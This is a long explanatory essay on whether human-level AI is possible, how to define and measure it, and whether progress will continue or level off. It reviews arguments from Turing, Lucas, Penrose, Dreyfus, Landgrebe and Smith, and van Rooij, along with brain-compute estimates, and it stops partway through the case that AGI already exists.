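# Human-Level AI: Whether It Is Possible, How to Judge It, and Whether Progress Will Continue or Level Off

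## The three questions and the terms they need

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of mental tasks. It is commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though that term has no agreed definition. Machines have long beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess, but researchers disagree on three questions about machines that would match people broadly. What does "human-level" mean for a machine that far exceeds people at some tasks and trails them at others? Is human-level AI possible? Will AI keep improving exponentially, as its main inputs have grown for a decade, or level off before reaching human level?

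How high we set the bar for human-level AI determines how much of the other questions remains open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that people defend "AGI is here" and "AGI is decades away" with overlapping evidence. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

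Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets a low bar for AGI. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), he holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything a user put to them in words. If that is enough, AGI is possible because it already exists, and growth curves can be used only to predict how much better it will get.

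If the bar for human-level AI is high, whether progress will continue becomes the decisive question. Expert surveys have defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No system meets that definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the same term for a much milder standard, under which a machine qualifies if it can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Small changes in wording shift the forecasts a long way. Aguilera Briones cites a median date of 2047 for the stricter definition, and 2116 for a 50% chance of full automation of labour. Both forecasts are old by now, but they are 69 years apart even though they describe nearly the same achievement.

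### Models, agents and tests

Most of the systems in this dispute are language models, programs that predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text. Each contains a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network by running enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that its predictions come closer to the word that actually followed. Musser notes that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In later rounds of training, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

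Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. A reasoning model uses more compute when answering because it first writes out a long series of intermediate steps, which tends to help on hard problems. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, as well as give answers. It reads the result of each action, picks the next step and continues until it finishes the task. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act.

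Harnesses complicate any comparison with people. The same model may fail a task in a minimal harness and pass it in a more elaborate one, so a score measures the model and harness together. It is also unclear which tools people should be allowed in a fair comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that the human standard rises as people's tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. The report therefore defines its standard for AGI as today's median individual on most cognitive tasks.

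A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, because anyone can repeat them cheaply and they test every system on the same questions. But he adds that competitors on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, optimise for the benchmark, and the winning entries often fit it so closely that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

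### What is growing

People who call AI progress exponential may mean growth in inputs, in test scores or in useful ability, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The inputs are the easiest to measure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and that spending on compute has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithmic progress, which gets the same result from less compute, contributes another factor of about 3 a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in what they call effective compute, a doubling about every three and a half months. They warn that each factor is uncertain, and the uncertainty compounds over time. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, while ten years of fivefold growth would multiply it by about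 10 million.

A percentage score cannot pass 100, so it must flatten in the end, whatever happens to the systems being tested. A score can also rise without much ability behind it. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

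Useful ability is what a system gets done for people outside a test, and it has no agreed unit. It can grow even when the system does nothing new. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made "AGI" a common term, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model does only things he could do himself, but faster, so he gets more done. Useful ability can also grow as prices fall. If the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues think is a conservative estimate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Use could then spread very fast even if the best systems did not improve.

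How do inputs turn into ability? Suppose effective compute C grows tenfold a year, so that C = 10^t after t years. If every tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount b of ability, then

ability = a + b·log10(C) = a + b·t

and ability rises in a straight line. If ability is proportional to C, it grows tenfold a year as well. Genewein and colleagues regard both outcomes, and anything between them, as possible. Two people can therefore agree on every figure for chips and spending and still disagree about whether AI is improving exponentially.

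### Exponential and logistic curves

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

h(t) = h0·2^(t/d)

Here h0 is the quantity at time zero and d is the doubling time. Growth towards a ceiling often follows a logistic curve instead, which has the shape of an S:

h(t) = K/(1+e^(-r(t-t0)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and t0 is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and the gain per year is largest. Long before t0, the term e^(-r(t-t0)) is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters. The formula is then approximately K·e^(r(t-t0)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of d = ln 2/r.

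The table compares the two in arbitrary units, for a doubling time of one year, a ceiling of 1,000 and an inflection point at year 10.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 3.91 | 3.89 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 6% |
| 8 | 250 | 200 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 12 | 4,000 | 800 | 80% |
| 14 | 16,000 | 941 | 94% |

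For the first five years the gap is 3% or less, which ordinary measurement error would hide. The height of the ceiling is just as hard to estimate early on. A logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling of a million would be about 6% higher than this one in year 6 and nearly 17 times as high in year 14. So a good exponential fit to past data does not rule out a plateau, and we cannot predict when growth will end just from the fact that all real growth does. Each side needs a separate reason, based on chips, data, money or algorithms, for where it places the ceiling.

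It also matters whether the ceiling is above or below human level. If the ceiling is 1,000 and human level is 2,000 on this scale, machines never reach human level. If human level is 100, they pass it in year 7, before progress levels off. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together, because developers can copy programs and speed them up, which nobody can do with brains.

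Growth faster than exponential is also conceivable. If AI systems speed up AI research, the growth rate itself may rise as the systems improve. One form of such growth, called hyperbolic growth, follows a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues add that in nature friction usually slows such growth long before then, which again produces an S-shaped curve.

### Dartmouth, the name "AGI" and the moving goalposts

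The field began by assuming that human-level AI is possible. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues in August 1955, proposed a two-month, ten-man study based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it." They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and small, but thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. People still disagree about whether compute or ideas hold AI back.

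Over the next decades, researchers had most of their success with programs for single tasks, and those who still wanted the original goal needed a name for it. The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, warned of a new arms race. It defined the term practically, as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They need not be conscious. Gubrud also expected real systems to develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence rather than stop at it, which resembles the uneven profile of today's models.

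The name caught on separately, through a book. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and asked friends for a title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The working title had been "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too edgy because narrow AI is real in its own way, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007. Goertzel also had reservations about the new name, because no real intelligence is totally general.

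By then the field knew a pattern that many call the AI effect: people stop counting a feat as intelligence once a machine manages it. Tesler, in *CV*, gives his wording, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and notes that people usually misquote it as a remark about artificial intelligence. Chess is the standard example. In the 1970s many thought it drew on the whole of rational thought, but people soon stopped seeing it that way after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened with Go after AlphaGo beat the best players between 2015 and 2017. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard adds that it barely made the news when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone.

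Writers disagree about whether the critics are moving the goalposts unfairly. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Béchard cites, thinks that people demote each skill to something mechanical to keep humanity special. Chollet sides with the critics. Nobody is born knowing chess, so playing it well is good evidence that a person has a general ability to learn. A program can reach the same skill because its designers built in the knowledge or supplied unlimited practice. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the things chess involves. But Deep Blue won by searching through moves, and neither the program nor what its makers had learned was useful beyond similar board games.

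Chollet is right about Deep Blue, because the old test rested on an inference that holds for people but not for machines. But his argument works best against a system that does one thing. It is weaker against a model that handles many tasks it was not specifically trained for, unless the training data already contained something close to each of them. In 2019 Chollet allowed that descendants of the methods of the day might generalise better, and he asked for tests that control for prior knowledge and practice. A critic who names such a test in advance and accepts the result is not changing the standard after the fact.

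Musser remarks that AI companies, which once watched others redraw the line for human-level intelligence to exclude machines, are now trying to erase it. When Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Money depends on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and under the agreement that it and Microsoft revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any such declaration by OpenAI.

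## The view that machines cannot reach human level

The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have disputed this with claims that vary widely in strength. Some hold that human-level AI is impossible in principle, so no computer could match people, whatever its speed or program. Others hold that the present method of training a network on human data will never achieve it, though something else might. A weaker claim is that human-level AI is possible but would never be worth the cost. Many of the best-known arguments support a weaker claim than their authors made.

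### The objections Turing listed

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) answered nine objections to the idea that a machine could think, some of them briefly. To the theological objection, that God gave immortal souls only to people, Turing replied that it limits God's omnipotence, since God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine. He thought that people who found thinking machines too dreadful to believe in needed consolation more than refutation. He took the objection from extrasensory perception more seriously than most scientists would now, because he considered the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming, and he proposed putting the competitors in his imitation game in a "telepathy-proof room".

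The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody can know that other people think either. John Searle and Ned Block later gave stronger arguments that the right behaviour can occur without understanding.

Other critics granted that machines might do many things but insisted that they would never do some particular thing, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought these critics were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which had tiny memories and a single purpose.

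The nervous system also varies continuously, while a digital computer moves between separate states. A small error in measuring one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next, so a computer could not predict exactly what a brain will do. Turing replied that exact prediction is unnecessary. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will answer when asked for the value of pi, but it can choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

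The other three objections, from mathematics, from originality and from the informality of human behaviour, all have modern descendants.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result to argue that minds cannot be explained as machines.

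1. For any consistent system S that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula G which in effect reads "S cannot prove this formula".
2. If S proved G, then G would be false, and S would have proved something false. Lucas holds that a consistent system never does that, so S cannot prove G.
3. G is therefore true, and we can see that it is.
4. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. Every consistent machine that can do arithmetic therefore has a formula of this kind, which it cannot produce as true.
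5. Since we can see the truth of that formula, Lucas concludes, no machine is a complete or adequate model of the mind.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas were right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

Turing had already answered a version of this argument based on his own theorem about computers. Under that theorem, for any machine there are yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of machines that it answers wrongly or never answers. He pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too, and finding a question that defeats one machine does not show that it defeats all of them, since another machine may be able to answer it. Lucas (2003), looking back on his earlier paper in *Minds,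 Machines and Gödel*, explained that he used Gödel's theorem, though it is much harder to prove, because unlike Turing's it shows that the unprovable formula is true.

The best reply is that it shows this only on a condition. What anyone can prove about S is

if S is consistent, then G is true

and S can prove that as well. To get from there to G itself, a person has to know that S is consistent. For a small textbook system this may be easy. But Lucas needs it for a machine that supposedly matches all of a person's mathematical reasoning, so the person would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and no one can show that. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

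Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are more like malfunctions, because people give up a contradiction once they notice it. Careful people do, but correcting the errors they find does not show that none remain, and a programmer can make a machine that corrects its errors too. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas by the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, compares the argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". A well-known sentence credited to Whiteley, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", shows why. Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but it hardly follows that Lucas has an inferior mind.

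The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following any algorithm they could know to be sound, where a sound algorithm proves only truths. The second book adds a version meant to avoid the problem of consistency. Suppose that I am the system F. I trust my own reasoning, so I also trust F together with whatever follows from the supposition that I am F. I can then see that the Gödel formula for this enlarged system is true. The system cannot prove that formula, yet by supposition it contains all my reasoning, so I am not F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that I know my own reasoning to be sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not I am a machine.

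AI systems have now proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but this does not directly refute Lucas or Penrose. A machine could prove every theorem that anyone has ever cared about and still have a Gödel formula that it could not prove. The proofs do show that this limit matters little for human-level AI. The Gödel formula for a large program would be enormously long and useless, so failing to prove it need not stop the program from doing a mathematician's work. The proofs also weaken Penrose's broader suggestion that mathematical insight needs something beyond computation, since machines now get results that people thought required insight.

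Even if the argument were sound, it would rule out less than it seems to. Lucas allowed that people might one day build something from silicon that had a mind of its own, but he would no longer have called it a machine. Penrose thought the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, but his view would still allow engineers to build a device that uses the same processes.

### Rules, skill and complex systems

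The argument from the informality of behaviour starts from the premise, which Turing accepted, that nobody can write rules that tell a person what to do in every circumstance. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might make both appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause some difficulty later. The objectors reason that a person who lived by a definite set of rules would be a machine, that there is no such set of rules, and that people are therefore not machines.

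Turing pointed out that the conclusion does not follow, because living by rules of conduct may be only one way of being a machine. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are the laws of nature applied to a human body. People clearly lack a complete set of rules of conduct, but they may still obey complete laws of behaviour. Failing to find such laws would do little to prove that none exist. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

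The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the argument from informality into a detailed criticism of AI research in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of his day worked from explicit facts and rules. He argued that a good driver or chess player mostly does not consult rules but sees what the situation calls for. Writing the skill down does not help, because each rule needs further rules about when it applies, and those need others. In his view, people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice in a shared world, so they know what matters before they start to reason.

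This was a good criticism of AI based on handwritten rules, but most current systems learn from examples instead. Dreyfus accepted in the 1992 edition of his book that neural networks avoid this part of his objection, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human needs and a human-like body. Turing had answered an earlier form of that worry with the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood. He took her education to show that a pupil can learn without the usual senses as long as pupil and teacher can communicate with each other. Keller did have a body and a sense of touch, so her example doesn't show that a mind can do without all the senses. Whether language models need bodies to match people at mental tasks is an empirical question, and if they do, engineers can connect them to robots.

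#### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the stronger conclusion that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They call their position a strict form of materialism and do not appeal to a soul or to anything outside physics. Their argument has four steps.

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. A complex system in their sense evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states.
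2. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce the behaviour of the whole system, however powerful it is.

Most of the weight rests on the second step, which they support with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. A player's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

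(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

A single player who plays for a long time will win about half the rounds, and so faces a typical factor of

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, mean wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. The mean comes from a very small number of extremely lucky players.

They argue that machine learning has the same problem. Training makes a model's average error on past examples small, and statistical theory guarantees similar performance on new examples only if they come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing situations that come from a different distribution. Good performance in training and testing therefore does not guarantee good performance afterwards.

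The lack of a guarantee does not show that the model will fail. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to such situations without preparation, and they even define intelligence as this ability. So at least one physical system can cope with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it, and they need a reason why a computer could not do the same. Their answer is that the computer would have to model the brain. But human-level AI, in the sense of matching people at tasks, requires only behaviour as good as a person's, just as a computer imitating Turing's differential analyser needs only to give the right sort of answer.

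They accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and they count language models among them. The question is then how good a partial model can get, and non-ergodicity does not set a limit on that. The atmosphere is also a complex system that nobody can model exactly, but weather models are useful for several days ahead.

Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, which is that machines will not cope with sequences absent from their training data. New machine proofs of open problems count against a literal reading, because the training data could not have contained a proof that nobody had found. They could reply that these proofs recombine familiar steps, but so do most proofs by people. Their second prediction is closer to Dreyfus's view. They think machines cannot acquire practical intelligence, which works unconsciously and supports the rest of thought, because no suitable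 training data could ever exist. That may be true of written text, but they would also have to show that cameras, touch sensors and practice cannot supply the data.

### Originality and learning from data

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything". She said it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. By this reasoning, if nobody knows how to order a machine to think originally, no computer will ever do so.

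Turing replied that machines took him by surprise all the time, usually because he had not worked out what his own instructions implied. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. His fuller answer was to build a machine that learns. He estimated that sixty people each writing a thousand digits of program a day could produce a program for an adult mind in about fifty years if they wasted nothing, and he wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This describes the developers of today's language models fairly well, since they choose the training method and the data but do not write the rules the network ends up with.

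So the objection now has to be about whether a network can learn the right behaviour, not whether it could represent it. A mathematical result from 1989, the universal approximation theorem, shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem does not show that training will find the right network. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists have since tried to prove that training cannot find it in any reasonable time.

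#### The proof by van Rooij and colleagues

In van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the central character is an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like program from data under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution D. Each one pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The examples contain no errors or bias. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program of manageable size definitely exists. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A for which

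Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that would be human-like in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a blind guess is human-like. The number n is the length of the longest description of a situation, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. This margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method itself needs only a similarly small chance of success.

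Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this undemanding task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish the second. Their proof is by contradiction.

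1. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that each pair a string x with a single bit y. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to work out which of these is the case.
2. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.
3. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, run it several times, and test the programs it produces on fresh examples. If the best of them beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is no such program.
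4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 2. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Step 2 relies on a result from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard under randomised reductions. A fast method for learning them would therefore yield fast randomised methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, so the intractability result is conditional on that assumption.

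The more serious problem is in step 3. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the method in that step only has to work on human behaviour. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, however, can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. If AI-by-Learning means learning from human behaviour, a method for it may fail on those other examples, so there is no contradiction. If it means learning from any such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

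Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the photographs they look at have regularities that random dots lack. Guerzhoy shows that a proof that ignores this structure leads to false conclusions. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the same proof would show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. Neural networks have labelled ImageNet well since 2012. The proof would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

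Repairing the proof would require either a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, or some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. A person with a pen and a secret key can encrypt messages that no machine could learn to predict without the key, but, as Guerzhoy says, that is not an interesting failure. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn images easily because their structure suits images. Guerzhoy rightly concludes that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

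Existing language models make the strong reading of the theorem harder to believe. They are trained to predict what people write next, which is a human behaviour in a situation, and they do far better than chance at it. No finite test can refute a theorem about what happens as n grows, and van Rooij and colleagues expect rigorous tests to show that models go wrong in exponentially many situations. But the researchers also extend the result to single capacities such as language and perception, where doing slightly better than chance looks like a very low bar.

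Their proof also concerns human-likeness, which is different from human level. A chess program can beat every person alive without choosing the moves that people choose. Turing saw the same weakness in his own test, since a machine might do something that deserves to count as thinking but is very different from what a person does. So even a repaired proof would not settle whether a machine could match people's results by its own methods.

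Van Rooij and colleagues claim that nobody can achieve human-level AI in practice by learning from data, and certainly not in the next few decades. They do not claim that it is impossible in principle, and they assume throughout that cognition is a form of computation. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

### The brain as evidence that it is possible

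The main reason to think that human-level AI is possible is that human-level intelligence already exists in a physical object, the brain. Landgrebe and Smith set out the strongest version of this argument before rejecting it. In this version, the brain is a finite physical system whose state changes according to physical laws. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer, in his version a quantum one, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. It follows that a computer could simulate a brain.

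They object, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics. The physicist Penrose, for example, rejects the idea that all physics is computable. They also object that the simulation needs the exact starting state and the equations for about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody could measure all that. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one brain's history and would not predict an open world.

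These are good objections to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but they are weaker against the claim that human-level AI is possible, because a useful simulation can leave out most of the physics. An engineer who simulates an electronic calculator needs to know how its switches affect one another but can ignore the individual electrons. A simulated brain also only has to respond to an open world about as well as a real brain does, and real brains do not predict that world very well.

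In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not involve particles. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that if we do, there will be human-level AI. He concludes that there will be human-level AI before long unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Emulating a brain means simulating its parts closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The second premise is doubtful, because no one knows how much detail an emulation needs, and scanning a whole living brain at the level of its connections is far beyond present technology. But those are limits on instruments. Gödel's theorem has no bearing on them, and neither does the difficulty of learning from data, because an emulation copies the brain's structure and does not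 need to infer it from a person's behaviour.

Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or understanding, people, who have both, should be able to produce it too. Turing similarly compared changes to his child program with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that corrects it.

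Evolution is good evidence that human-level intelligence is possible, but poor evidence about how hard it is to produce. The process took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) also examines a selection effect. Observers like us exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so we would find ourselves on such a planet even if intelligence almost never evolves. The evolutionary argument therefore cannot show that Chalmers's timescale of centuries is long enough.

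### What it would cost to match a brain

If the obstacle is cost, it matters how much computation a brain does. Estimates in 1950 put the brain's storage capacity between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end, thought that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, and would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ to do well in his test. He also thought that machines were already fast enough, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

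The most thorough modern estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. It compares four methods of estimating the computation needed, measured in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer does in a second.

- The mechanistic method counts what the brain's parts do. Signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. Allowing between 1 and 100 operations for each crossing gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
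- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina or part of the visual system, and scales up from the computation that a machine needs for that job.
- The limit method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on about 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, that is also a ceiling on operations.
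- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information between their parts. Carlsmith thought it promising but did not get a firm number from it.

He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Both estimates assume the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

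Those figures differ by a factor of a million. A single leading AI chip of 2022 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI systems use. If that is enough to match a brain and the chip rents for $2 an hour, the hardware is much cheaper than most people's wages. If it takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, the same work would need a million chips, cost $2 million an hour and use about 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a fair-sized power station. Human-level AI would then be possible but far too expensive for ordinary work. If the compute a dollar buys kept growing 1.5 times a year, the long-run rate that Genewein and colleagues give, the price would fall to $2 an hour in about 34 years.

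The claim that human-level AI will never be worth the cost therefore depends on more than a high estimate of the brain's computation. It also requires either that the price of computation stop falling well before that much becomes affordable, or that finding the right software cost more than anyone will pay. Carlsmith's figures do not cover the search for software, because they estimate only the computation needed to run a mind. Training one may take far more, as evolution and human childhood both suggest.

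## The view that human-level AI already exists

Some researchers think human-level AI already exists, which would settle whether it is possible. Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, argued this in 2023 with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. Modern computers are far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general-purpose, since people could program it for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected later models to improve on the early ones in the same way, but thought the early ones were already general.

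Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters language gains a much broader ability. People are different, since brain damage can destroy someone's language but leave them able to play chess or do mathematics. Even if he is right about machines, showing that AI has reached human level requires evidence of skill as well as breadth, because a system could attempt everything and do most of it badly.

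### The argument of Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) tried to show both in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment at length, and Erika Johnson summarises it for the university. They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The argument has four steps.

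1. General intelligence comes in degrees, and any exact threshold is arbitrary. We can still recognise clear cases. People have it, and a pocket calculator does not.
2. It consists of breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. It does not require perfection or mastery of every area, because no individual person has either. It also does not require a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
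3. We do not look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from what they say and do and from the problems they solve. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates, and the same should apply to machines.
4. The evidence for the best language models is already stronger than what we usually ask of a person. They therefore have general intelligence.

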